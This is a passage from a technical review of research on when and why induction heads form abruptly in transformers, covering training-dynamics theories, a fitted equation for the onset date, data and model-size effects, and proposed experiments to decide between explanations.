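| Signal | 0.167 | 0 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.036 |

The signal is strongest at a distance of one token back, but distances of three and five also get some. This fits Edelman and colleagues' observation that the first layer of real transformers favoured odd distances shortly before the second drop, although only a distance of one is useful.

The formula also suggests another reason their altered chains were easier. With two kinds of token, single-token counts are uninformative only if both kinds repeat with the same probability. If that probability is uniformly distributed, the signal for one token back is 0.333 instead of 0.167. Removing the simple solution would then also double the signal for the correct one, so the faster learning would not measure the delay the simple solution had caused.

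Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, also train the first layer before the second. Their target has two parts. One is a fixed rule that copies the token two places before the current one, and the other needs an induction head. In the second stage of training the model soon learns most of the fixed rule, then reaches a plateau, and then learns the induction part abruptly. If the fixed rule has $r$ times the weight of the induction part, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to

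$$(1+r)^2\,T\,\ln(1/\varepsilon),$$

where $T$ is the sequence length and $\varepsilon$ the initial size of the weights. The logarithm comes from matching, which depends on a product of a query weight and a key weight and so grows exponentially from a small value. The fixed rule depends on a single position weight and has no such delay.

The duration of this plateau grows linearly with the sequence length, not quadratically, because the first layer has already finished learning. This matches the equations of Muşat and colleagues, in which $\dot\beta$ is about $1/N$ instead of $1/(2N^2)$ if $a_1$ is 1 from the start.

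Bietti and colleagues gave an earlier argument of this type in *Birth of a Transformer*, for a task that mixes fixed pair frequencies with copying from the context. According to Muşat and colleagues, it shows that an induction head can emerge after three gradient steps. Edelman and colleagues describe the steps as top-down, from the output towards the input. Nichani and colleagues call the argument heuristic because it uses a modified architecture and reaches the circuit only approximately.

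### Heads that start on the same pattern

All these models have one head for each job. With several heads, training also determines which head does what. In Yüksel and colleagues' model, all three heads first settled on the most influential of three groups of positions, then two of them moved to the other groups. The researchers call the early phase competitive and the later one cooperative.

While three heads share one pattern, each supplies part of the same output. When one leaves the shared pattern, the other two have to make up for the part it supplied. Yüksel and colleagues analyse this in a simplified version of the model, where the shared pattern is close to a saddle point and small differences between the heads let one escape.

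The number of stages depended on the data. When the three groups were equally influential, the model learned one of them first and the other two at the same time, so there were two jumps instead of three. Larger differences in influence separated the jumps more clearly.

This model has a single attention layer, so it can't form an ordinary induction circuit. It may still help explain why all eight second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' model behaved like induction heads. That model's task needs only one matching pattern, so once the heads had converged on it, they had no other pattern to move to.

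### Comparing the orders

The studies seem to disagree about which attention layer comes first.

| Study | Order | Does the order come from training? |
|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | Output, matching, previous token | Yes |
| Reddy | Output, then the two attention patterns together | Yes |
| Edelman and colleagues, simplified model | Matching, previous token | Yes, but there is no output weight to learn |
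| Nichani and colleagues | Previous token, matching | No, the researchers set it |
| Wang and colleagues | Previous token, then the second layer | No, the researchers set it |

The two proofs at the bottom of the table are consistent with the others. Nichani and colleagues start the second layer with a small amount of correct matching, and the gradient on the first layer is proportional to that amount. In the three models at the top of the table, the first layer also can't learn which token to attend to until the second layer matches a little, but that matching has to develop during training. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the first layer can learn to attend to the previous token before matching begins, because the second-layer head for the fixed rule also depends on it. That head does no matching, but it reads the first layer's output and can copy the right token only if that output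 contains the previous token.

Reddy found that both attention patterns appear together, which is also compatible with matching starting first. Reddy measured attention, and in Muşat and colleagues' equations both attention patterns sharpen in the final burst, long after $\beta$ has started to grow.

There is more evidence that the output weights start learning before attention does. Chen, Lin and colleagues found this in a one-layer model, where the embedding and output weights grew while queries and keys barely changed. Singh and colleagues' network learned to output the two labels in the context before it could choose between them. But Yüksel and colleagues infer that each pattern and its output weights develop together. Their evidence shows only what the model has finished learning at each stage, not which part started first.

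The results seem to conflict more sharply on the effect of the simpler solution, which helps in Reddy's task but seems to cause a delay on Markov chains. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. In Reddy's task, guessing among the labels in the context trains the output weight, which the finished circuit also needs. On Markov chains, counting single tokens pushes the first layer to attend to the current token, and the network has to unlearn this to form the finished circuit. In the model of Wang and colleagues, separate second-layer heads learn the two parts of the target independently, so learning the fixed rule doesn't interfere with the induction head.

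None of these results establishes the order in which a language model learns the parts. In most of the artificial tasks, attending to the previous token is of little use until matching begins. Ordinary text is more like Wang and colleagues' task, because a previous-token head can be useful before any induction head exists. If previous-token heads form in a language model for this reason, the first layer could be ready long before matching starts. The wait would then grow roughly in proportion to the context length rather than its square.

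## What sets the date: data, model size and chance

How soon a language model forms induction heads depends strongly on how much text it processes at each training step. Repetition in that text affects how strong the heads become and whether they form at all. With a longer context, language models usually form the heads after fewer steps, although theories of small models imply that a longer context should delay them. Model size seems to have little effect on when the first induction head appears, except perhaps in very small models, but larger models gain some copying abilities earlier.

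### An equation for the date

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models like GPT-2 on a billion tokens of English web text. Most had 50 million parameters and two layers, but some had 125 or 350 million parameters and up to 24 layers. They varied the number of sequences in each batch, $B$, and the number of tokens in each sequence, $C$. They plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and dated the phase change to the end of the first segment, where the score starts to rise.

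After adding six Pythia models, they had 35 runs in which induction heads formed. The number of steps $U$ before the rise was approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}} .$$

Both exponents lie between 0, which would mean that a model needs a fixed number of steps, and 1, which would mean that it needs a fixed number of tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length reduces the steps by 35% and increases the tokens by 30%.

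For six combinations of batch and context, Aoyama and colleagues trained three seeds each. The table compares their average dates with the equation.

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Steps, observed | Steps, from the equation | Tokens seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
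| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the equation's accuracy. The number of tokens is $U \times B \times C$, so both values include $B \times C$, which varies by a factor of about 4,000 across the runs. In a stricter test, the equation was fitted to four fifths of the runs and explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the number of steps in the rest. The exponents are also approximate, since fitting only the six combinations in the table gives 0.47 for the batch and 0.59 for the context.

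The equation has no term for the learning rate, because all the GPT-2 models used the same one. In the small-model theories, the number of steps is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so the constant 13.26 probably wouldn't hold at a very different rate.

An early phase change isn't a sign of better training. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, batches of more than 64 sequences made the phase change happen earlier but left the model with a higher final loss. Every run used the same billion tokens, so runs with larger batches took fewer steps.

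### Why a longer context doesn't delay the head

Zucchet and colleagues found that the wait grew with context length, and in the equations of Muşat and colleagues it grows with the square of the number of pairs. In both cases only one prediction per sequence counts toward the loss, so a longer sequence adds irrelevant tokens that attention must exclude but no training signal. A language model, however, predicts every token, so doubling the sequence length also doubles the number of predictions per step.

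Longer sequences also contain more repetition. Aoyama and colleagues' counts for their web text imply that about 1.2% of tokens complete a repeated pair in a 64-token context and about 6.3% in a 1,024-token context.

Their equation gives a rough estimate of how context length affects the number of steps, apart from supplying more tokens. If the context doubles and the batch halves, each step has the same number of tokens, and the number of steps is multiplied by $2^{0.37-0.62}$, a 16% reduction. With the exponents from the six combinations, it falls by only 8%. The extra repetition in a longer context thus seems to help slightly more than the harder search hurts, though the difference is small enough to be uncertain.

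The theories may therefore be right about the search even though they get the direction wrong for language models. In the table, going from 64 to 256 tokens with 16 sequences per batch reduces the steps by two thirds, and going from 256 to 1,024 halves them. The last doubling, to 2,048, reduces them by only 11%. In another set of runs, with 128 sequences per batch and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the date moved later again at the longest contexts. They suggest that the other benefits level off and the difficulty of finding the right token then has the larger effect. They haven't shown that this is the cause, or that the reversal happens consistently, so the equation is a poor guide to contexts much longer than 2,048 tokens.

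### How much repetition a model needs

Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. To check whether a lack of repetition was responsible, Aoyama and colleagues kept batch size and context length fixed and varied the share of passages containing a repeated pair of tokens from 30% to 100%. At 30%, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and end higher, but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began. With only seven settings to compare, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

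They then separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", three of the nine words are repeats ("the" twice and "cat" once), so the frequency is one third. Only one of these three, the last "the", is followed by the same word as before, so the reliability is also one third.

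To vary these properties, the researchers generated text from the pair statistics of real web text and imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token sequence. They trained 60 models in this way. Induction heads formed in some and not in others, with a clear boundary at roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378} .$$

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
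|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability was 0.9, but not when the frequency was 0.9 and the reliability was 0.1, although both datasets contain the same number of repeated pairs. This is probably because copying gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten when the reliability is 0.1.

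This boundary doesn't carry over directly to real text. With a context length of 64 tokens, the web text has a frequency of about 0.17 and an average reliability of about 0.07. This is well below the boundary, yet models trained on it at that length did form induction heads. The average probably doesn't reflect the repetition that matters, because reliability varies a lot between passages of real text. A name or a piece of code may repeat almost perfectly while common words don't. The generated text uses the same repetition rate for every token, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether this is realistic.

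In a final experiment, they replaced the real pair statistics with artificial ones. They compared a uniform distribution of tokens with two uneven ones, one of them Zipfian, in which a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words. They also varied whether tokens fell into categories that behave alike, as nouns and verbs do. Neither property made a difference when repetition was very low or very high. Close to the boundary, with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the data had both a Zipfian distribution and categories.

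When the underlying statistics made each token independent of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with the most repetition. Some of these models still copied successfully by other measures, so they may have used a different mechanism.

### Burstiness and rare classes

Much of the interest in how data affects in-context learning goes back to *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, by Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022). They trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of eight labelled characters from the Omniglot dataset, followed by a character to label. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels or look them up in the context. In "bursty" sequences, the final character's class appeared three times among the eight examples. To test for in-context learning, they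 used new characters with randomly assigned labels.

In-context learning became stronger as the share of bursty sequences rose and as the number of classes increased from 100 to 1,600. Both were necessary. Giving each class several possible labels and using more varied drawings of each character also helped. Most of these changes make memorising harder, which probably explains why they favour using the context. This also explains an apparent conflict with Singh and colleagues, who found that more classes delayed the phase change. Labels in their task changed all the time, so there was no memorising to discourage, and extra classes only made matching harder.

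When Chan and colleagues made some classes much more common than others, the model's in-context learning weakened but its memory for the common classes improved. At a Zipf exponent of about 1, close to that of many languages, the skew let the model do well at both.

Later work on language models also finds that repetition within a context matters, but describes it more precisely. Aoyama and colleagues treat burstiness as a combination of frequency and reliability, and find that the shape of the token distribution matters only near the boundary. Chan and colleagues also measured something different, how well a model labels new classes rather than when an induction head appears. A property of the data could affect one without affecting the other.

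### No special batch

If induction heads form within a short stretch of training, perhaps the model happens to see some unusually helpful text just beforehand. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for such text by estimating how much each training sequence strengthens a particular head. For a sequence $z$, their influence score is

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla f ,$$

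where all the derivatives are with respect to that head's weights only. $L(z)$ is the loss on the sequence, $H$ describes the curvature of the average loss, and $f$ measures how much the head raises the correct token's score on repeated random text. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ estimates how giving $z$ more weight in training would change the head, and multiplying by $\nabla f$ converts this into a change in induction. A positive score means that the sequence helps.

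They retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, on the original data in the original order. They scored the influence of every sequence from the period when the head formed, about a million sequences for the smallest model. Very repetitive material, such as XML, LaTeX, program code and strings of meaningless characters, scored highest. The top 10% of sequences accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

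Retraining confirmed that these sequences matter. Ignoring the gradients from the top 10% or fewer delayed or weakened the head, and repeating those sequences made it form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random sequences had almost no effect. Chen, Luo and Pan found that adding other text with matching repeated pairs and triples helped less than the sequences they had selected, so the score reflects more than simple repetition. Artificial text built from the patterns in the best sequences raised the induction score at the end of the formation period by 10–16%, depending on the model.

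However, influential sequences were spread evenly over training rather than concentrated just before the phase change. For the 14-million-parameter model, the researchers replaced the influential sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from other periods, ranging from 400 steps earlier to 500 steps later. Replacements from every period worked better than random ones. When they ignored a random 95% of all sequences, the induction score still rose noticeably.

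If a single batch had triggered the change, influential sequences should have clustered around that time, text from another period should have been a poor substitute, and discarding 95% of the data should usually have removed the trigger. The masking result is the most informative of the three. The even spread of influential sequences is weaker evidence because training text is normally shuffled, so helpful material would be spread evenly anyway. It mainly rules out a change in the data as the cause. The masking result has limits too, because a noticeable rise in the score doesn't mean the head has fully formed. Some slowing would be expected, since according to the equation from Aoyama and colleagues, training throughout with one twentieth of the batch would take about three times as many steps.

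The similarity between seeds also counts against a chance trigger. If a rare event were equally likely to start the change at every step, the standard deviation of the wait between seeds would be about 100% of the mean. In the six combinations in the first table, it was only 2–16%. These figures are imprecise because the checkpoints were widely spaced, but they are far below 100%.

Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that induction heads develop through steady accumulation, and that the phase change comes once the number of training tokens reaches a critical threshold. Steady accumulation fits the small-model theories well, since in them the data push the weights in much the same way throughout, and the weights respond faster later because they have already changed. But there can't be one threshold for all training runs, because the number of tokens seen before the change ranges from 21 to 426 million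 in the table. Accumulation also doesn't explain why the change is so steep without the feedback between parts of the circuit.

### Model size and chance

Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of model size on when induction heads start to form, and they dropped model size from their equation. Their estimate of the effect is close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval is consistent with a model ten times as large starting to form them about a quarter earlier or a third later.

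The retrained Pythia models suggest that size does matter at the bottom of the range. All four saw the same batches, but the period that Chen, Luo and Pan chose to cover the head's formation ended at about step 2,000 for the model with 14 million parameters, 1,200 for 31 million, 1,000 for 70 million and 800 for 160 million. These endpoints are approximate and mark when the head was working well, not when it began to form. Even so, the smallest model was clearly late. Its score rose steeply only from about step 1,200, while the equation predicts a start at around step 390 for Pythia's batches. The two smallest models aren't among the 35 runs behind the equation. The difference between the two larger models would be hard to see in the public Pythia checkpoints, which skip from step 512 to step 1,000.

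Size may hardly matter above 70 million parameters, but Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learned to repeat numbers and continue lists earlier on average, with wide differences between seeds. The two results concern different events. Aoyama and colleagues test the best head in the whole model on random tokens, so one general-purpose head is enough, and nearly all text contains repetition that helps train it. A particular ability may need several heads to attend correctly to one kind of content that may be rare in the training text, so a larger model's extra heads could help more.

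A plausible explanation for the difference is that model size and chance matter little when the training signal is strong, and much more when it is weak. The difference isn't simply between attention and behaviour, because Aoyama and colleagues also measured how accurately their models completed repeated random sequences, and when this accuracy improved didn't depend significantly on model size either.

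The addition experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which used hundreds of seeds, supports this for abilities at the end of training. Once the models had three layers, or two heads per layer, some runs succeeded on numbers longer than those in training. Just above that size most runs still failed, and the share that succeeded grew gradually as the models got larger. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a larger size. A researcher who trained one model of each size could mistake that larger size for the minimum at which the ability is possible.

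The same study found a similar split in language models. The researchers took two Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% exam questions, some runs of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero because they hadn't relearned how to answer in the required format, while the rest scored 25% or more, at least as good as guessing. Using a larger model and adding more relevant data had much the same effect. The model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached the guessing level or better, and so did the smaller model when exam questions made up more than 20% of the data.

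These results concern whether a run has an ability when training ends, which may be related to when it would gain that ability. Suppose that five runs would learn a task after 40,000, 60,000, 90,000, 130,000 and 200,000 steps. If training stops at step 100,000, three succeed and two fail. A larger model or more relevant data could raise the success rate just by making runs learn the task sooner. Some failed runs may instead have settled on a different solution that longer training wouldn't change, and final scores don't show which runs did this and which only needed more time.

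### When in-context learning fades

A model that learns to use the context can later lose some of that ability. In some of the experiments by Chan and colleagues, models first relied on the context and later moved towards memorised labels, losing some of their ability to label new classes. Both strategies could answer the bursty training sequences. Once the model had memorised the labels, using the context reduced the loss little further, so training did little to preserve that ability.

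Copying remains more useful in ordinary text, because the text constantly introduces names and phrases that the model can't have memorised. The experiments with skewed frequencies support this. At a Zipf exponent of 1, the models never memorised the rare classes, and in-context learning was still strong after 400,000 steps. The in-context learning score also stayed roughly constant until the end of training in the language models of Olsson and colleagues.

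Individual induction heads are less stable than the ability they support. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the induction score of the strongest head stopped rising after about step 2,000 and then fluctuated. When Chen, Luo and Pan changed the training data of the 160-million-parameter model, some induction heads became much weaker while others grew stronger. Xu also found that many early induction heads later take on other roles.

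## Which experiments would decide between the explanations

There are at least four possible explanations for why attention heads form abruptly. Two come from equations for how weights change. In one, several parts of the network multiply together, and in the other, uniform attention gives a weak training signal. A third is that the change is a phase transition in the strict sense, and a fourth is that the wait before it is due to chance. Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation, so the most useful experiments are those for which the explanations predict different results.

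### What an explanation has to do

A good explanation should predict when a head will form and which head it will be. The equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to 35 training runs predicts the timing from batch size and context length, but it doesn't identify the head or derive the timing from a mechanism.

An explanation should also correctly predict what happens when researchers intervene during training. Removing a head from a finished model can't test this, because training is already over. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a more informative design, the forked run, in which researchers start several copies from one checkpoint, change a single factor such as the order of the data, and compare the results. Forking at different points in training can show when an outcome becomes fixed. In experiments by Frankle and colleagues that the survey describes, copies that split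 off early could end in separate low-loss regions, while copies that split off later tended to end in the same one.

Finally, the explanation has to work for models trained on natural text, since most of the theories come from artificial tasks that score only one prediction per sequence.

### Five questions from 2022

In 2022, interpretability researchers were asking why a two-layer attention-only model goes through a phase change when it trains on repeated random tokens. The clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues and the equations in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* largely answer this for closely related tasks. In repeated random text, however, every token in the second copy is predictable, and a model can lower its loss partway without an induction head. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a block of 50 tokens, spreading the probability over tokens already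 seen lowers the loss on the second copy from 10.8 to about 3.9 nats. Only removing the rest requires an induction head. It is still unclear how much of the delay before the phase change arises because the circuit depends on a product of its parts, and how much because attention is spread thinly.

Initial weights might also give some heads an advantage, or prevent induction heads from forming at all. When Singh and colleagues trained their model with one second-layer head at a time, the initial weights affected when the head learned but didn't prevent it from learning. A stricter test would train a model built from the slowest heads of several others, but none of the studies discussed here did this.

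Researchers also wanted a progress measure for the pair of heads in the circuit. One candidate is the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which measures how strongly a later head's keys read what an earlier head writes:

$$C = \frac{\|W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\|}{\|W_{QK}\|\,\|W_{OV}\|}.$$

Here $W_{OV}$ combines the earlier head's value and output matrices, $W_{QK}$ combines the later head's query and key matrices, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the overall size of a matrix. The usual head measures give little warning. Aoyama and colleagues found that models always became good at repeating random sequences after their prefix-matching scores jumped, but the gap was small in the run they plot.

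Barez and colleagues describe a more general candidate, the refined local learning coefficient, which measures how flat the loss surface is around a single head's weights. In a two-layer model, its curves for different types of head gradually separated during training, and researchers didn't need to know in advance what type of head to look for. But it takes a lot of compute, and so far researchers have applied it only to toy models.

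A related question was whether the initial weights reveal which heads will pair up first. A calculation for a simpler network suggests they might. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) analyses networks without attention that see each example once. During the plateau, the main fall in loss grows as

$$\frac{\mu_0}{N}\left(e^{2\omega t}-1\right),$$

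where $\mu_0$ measures the squared overlap between the initial weights and the solution, $N$ is the number of input dimensions and $\omega$ is a growth rate. The wait is therefore roughly $\ln(N/\mu_0)/(2\omega)$. With $N=1{,}000$, doubling an initial overlap of $\mu_0=1$ shortens it by 10%. If attention heads behave similarly, the head with the largest initial overlap should usually win, and seeds should differ only modestly in their dates. In Singh and colleagues' model, the head that learned fastest alone was also the strongest in the full model, which is compatible with this, but they didn't try to predict the winner from its initial weights.

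The broadest question was whether smooth loss curves are the sum of many tiny phase changes. The theory of Michaud and colleagues and the search by Kangaslahti and colleagues make this plausible. Barez and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues (2024) followed the loss on a million individual tokens through five training runs and found that it rose and fell suddenly at consistent points across the runs. That consistency makes it unlikely that the jumps are just noise, but it doesn't show what share of all learning happens in jumps.

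### A switch between favoured patterns

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, apply statistical physics to one part of the induction circuit. Their model has a single attention head and must output, at each position, the token before it. They ask which attention pattern is most probable after training on $P$ sequences:

$$p(\text{pattern}\mid\text{data}) \propto e^{-S(\text{pattern})}.$$

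An attention pattern has a low $S$ if it fits the data and many plausible settings of the weights produce it. Two numbers, called order parameters, summarise the state of the system. One measures how much the pattern resembles uniform attention, and the other measures how much it resembles perfect attention to the previous token.

With softmax attention, $S$ has two minima, one near uniform attention and one near copying. More data deepens the copying minimum until the two are equally deep at about 300 sequences. Beyond that point, the favoured pattern switches abruptly to copying, which is a first-order transition, like melting ice. With linear attention, the head starts to use the context through a continuous transition, then shifts gradually from uniform attention to copying. Networks trained with Adam followed both predictions closely.

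The horizontal axis here is the amount of data, and each point is a separate model at the end of training. This is an equilibrium theory, which means that it predicts which pattern a model should settle on, but not how many steps that takes. Lavie and colleagues argue that measured timescales can't distinguish a true transition from a gradual one. Likewise, a jump as the dataset grows doesn't explain a jump during a single run.

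They conclude that softmax copying appears with no precursor signal. That may be true of models that have converged, but it doesn't rule out early signs during a training run. In the softmax toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, the output weight grows well before the loss visibly falls.

### A wait that depends on chance

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports that plateau length varies widely between seeds. It attributes this variation to escape from a saddle point, where the time needed to line up with a shallow downhill direction is random. The evidence is thin because each condition had only three seeds. Doubling the training set from 10,000 to 20,000 examples also lengthened the plateau, from about 1,600 steps to about 3,950.

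Chance seems to matter less for induction heads in general than for the specific copying abilities that Baherwani and colleagues studied. In the runs of Aoyama and colleagues, the time at which the heads formed varied between seeds by at most 16% of its average.

### What each account predicts

The table compares the four accounts in their pure forms. P marks a prediction from published work and I marks one inferred here.

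| Change or measurement | Multiplied parts | Weak signal | Equilibrium transition | Random escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller initial weights | Wait grows without limit (P) | Wait levels off (I) | No effect once training settles (I) | Longer wait (I) |
| Longer context | No effect by itself (I) | Longer wait (P) | More sequences needed, roughly as $L\ln^2 L$ for length $L$ (P) | No clear prediction |
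| Linear instead of softmax attention | Plateau and drop remain (I) | Depends on how the scores are scaled (I) | Gradual shift instead of a jump (P) | No clear prediction |
| Dates across seeds | Small spread with two parts, larger with three (I) | Small spread (I) | Same data threshold for all seeds (I) | Wide spread (P) |
| Formed head after its data become rare again | Can persist under weight decay, with three or more parts (I) | Can persist under weight decay (I) | Can persist past the threshold (I) | May disappear after a random delay (I) |

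Real transformers probably combine the first two explanations, because the weak-signal model already contains a product of attention and output weights. The test in the table's row on initial weights can still help separate them. If all the factors in a product start at zero, the product never grows. In the weak-signal model, however, the output weight has a gradient even when it starts at zero, so the wait approaches a fixed length as the initial weights shrink. The test needs a model with one matrix in place of separate query and key matrices, because queries and keys form a product of their own.

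Experiments with linear attention are hard to interpret because the wait depends on how the model scales its scores. In the weak-signal example with 512 tokens and 64 dimensions, the wait under softmax is about 5,100 units of time. With linear attention, the same calculation gives roughly 60 if the attention weights themselves are adjustable and start at $1/T$, and roughly 20,000 if the model instead divides adjustable scores by the context length, as the linear attention of Lavie and colleagues does. Gopalani and Hu found a shorter plateau with linear attention than with softmax, but a comparison like theirs can't be interpreted without knowing how each version scales its scores.

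The last row needs the most care, because several accounts allow a head to persist. Suppose three equal factors $x$ produce the circuit, a share $s$ of predictions rewards it, and weight decay has strength $\lambda$. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = s\,x^2(1-x^3) - \lambda x .$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$ and a starting value of 0.01, the circuit forms only if $s$ is above 0.1. Once formed, it persists until $s$ falls to about 0.002. Between those values, whether the model has the circuit depends on its history. With two factors, the circuit forms and dissolves at the same value of $s$, 0.001. The weak-signal equations can also have two stable states if weight decay acts on the output weight and the attention scores. In the 512-token example with $\lambda=0.001$, a model that starts from zero stays near uniform attention indefinitely, while a head that has already formed persists.

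The equilibrium account and the two based on training equations are therefore less opposed than they appear in the table. According to Lavie and colleagues, minimizing $S$ corresponds, in the limit they study, to gradient descent in continuous time with weight decay. The equilibrium theory describes where training can settle, and the other two describe how it gets there. Experiments still need to determine whether a language model on the plateau is slowly leaving an unstable point or is stuck in a stable state. If it is stuck, smooth gradient descent can't move it off the plateau, and only random noise or a change in the data or training settings can.

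### A blind forecast over many seeds

The first study would test whether researchers can predict which head will become an induction head, and when. A suitable model is the one that Aoyama and colleagues used most, which has two layers, eight heads per layer and 50 million parameters, and is trained on web text. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, its induction heads start to form at around step 3,200. Researchers would train the model from 100 different random seeds, for 6,000 steps each, and save a checkpoint every 50 steps.

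One team would use half of the runs to develop its measures, which could include composition scores at initialization, their growth since then, and the refined learning coefficient. For the other half, it would receive only the checkpoints up to step 1,500 and register a predicted date and second-layer head for each run before seeing the later checkpoints. The team could also briefly train a copy of each early checkpoint on repetitive text and time how soon a head forms. Barez and colleagues describe a similar idea, in which fine-tuning small models predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

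Forecasts of the date would have to beat the average date from the first half of the runs, which should be accurate to within about 16%. Forecasts of the head would have to beat a random choice, which is right one time in eight. The sealed set should also contain runs on text where only 30% of passages include a repeated pair, to show how often a measure predicts induction heads that do not form. Aoyama and colleagues found that none formed on such text.

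Training copies of the same partly trained network would test whether attention heads form by chance or through steady growth. At step 1,500, researchers would split each of ten runs into 20 copies that see the remaining data in different orders. If a rare random event ends the plateau, the standard deviation of the copies' remaining waits should be about equal to their mean. If the weights are growing steadily, nearly all copies should form the same head at nearly the same step. If the copies form different heads at nearly the same step, that would suggest that several heads are close to forming and small differences determine which one does.

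These experiments need little compute or storage. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the 100 runs need roughly $3\times10^{18}$ operations, or eight hours on a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ per second. The forks would take about 12 more hours, and the checkpoints of the 100 runs would take up about 2.4 terabytes.

Existing checkpoints can't replace these runs. The ones that Aoyama and colleagues saved near the time the heads form are 10 million tokens apart, or about 600 steps at this batch size. They judged Pythia to be the only public model family with early enough checkpoints, because OLMo's first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late. But Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. Researchers could fill this gap by retraining the models, as Chen, Luo and Pan did for four of the smaller ones. Training the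 160-million-parameter model for 1,200 steps with each of ten seeds would take about three days on the same processor.

### Clamping in a model trained on natural text

Singh and colleagues clamped parts of a circuit whose correct behaviour they knew exactly. In natural text, induction is only one of many useful computations, but its three parts still have simple definitions that depend only on the tokens:

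- To supply the previous-token step, give each second-layer key a copy of the preceding token's vector, in dimensions that nothing else uses.
- To supply matching, force one second-layer head to attend to every position that follows an earlier copy of the current token, or to the first token if there is none.
- To supply copying, add that head's attention weights directly to the prediction scores of the tokens it attends to, multiplied by a constant.

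The same 50-million-parameter model could then train under five conditions: nothing supplied, the previous-token step alone, copying alone, the previous-token step and matching, and the previous-token step and copying. The main outcome would be the loss on tokens that complete a repeated pair. The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues would be a useful second measure, but it also includes gains from other mechanisms.

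Supplying two of the three parts, so that the network only has to learn matching, would distinguish between the two leading explanations. If the plateau occurs because the parts' contributions multiply, it should disappear at any context length. If it occurs because attention is spread thinly across the context, it should remain and last longer in longer contexts. Singh and colleagues tested a version of this, but their sequences had only five tokens, which is too short to tell the explanations apart.

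In natural text, a longer context also brings more predictions and more repetition. To test the effect of the harder search alone, researchers could put 1,500 tokens of unrelated text before the same 512-token passages and leave predictions on the added text unscored. The number of scored predictions and the repetition within each passage would stay the same, but the head would have about four times as many tokens to choose from.

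The experiment also needs a sham clamp, in which the head attends to a random earlier token, because any fixed attention pattern might speed up learning by making the head's output more stable. Researchers could also supply matching at several strengths, as Singh and colleagues did, and check whether the plateau shrinks as the strength increases.

Five seeds in each condition at both lengths would make 50 runs, plus the controls, and would take about as much compute as the forecast. The results would hold for small models trained on web text. Extending them to models with billions of parameters would require training models from scratch in each condition, because every clamp has to be in place from the first step.

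### Reversing the data

The third study would look for two stable states by changing the data after a head has formed. It would use the generated text of Aoyama and colleagues, with the frequency of repeated tokens fixed at 0.1. At that frequency, heads did not form when the reliability of the repetition was 0.1 or 0.2, but they formed at every higher value tested.

Researchers would train five seeds at a reliability of 0.5, where heads should form, and five at 0.1, where they should not. They would then train copies of all ten models for another billion tokens at each of 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35. They would do this continued training with no weight decay, with the usual amount and with ten times as much. The 150 continued runs would take about five days on the processor assumed above.

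If both groups end with the same prefix-matching score at a given reliability, the model has one stable state at that reliability, and its history affects only how long it takes to get there. If the scores still differ under ordinary weight decay, even after four times as much training, there are probably two stable states. A difference that appears only without weight decay would be much weaker evidence, because nothing would remove a head that has stopped being useful. Copying can also remain slightly useful at low reliability, so researchers should compare the two groups' losses as well as their prefix-matching scores.

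A useful first step would be to repeat the test on Lavie and colleagues' task, by training a softmax model on 800 sequences, then on only 200 of them, and comparing the result with a model trained only on 200. Their results give some reason to expect no lasting difference. Above 300 sequences, the uniform pattern can still be a local minimum of $S$, yet all their softmax runs reached the favoured pattern. Some of their linear-attention runs got stuck in local minima, although the theory predicts a gradual change for linear attention. A barrier in $S$ between two attention patterns doesn't have to trap the weights, because they can move in many more directions than the two order parameters describe.
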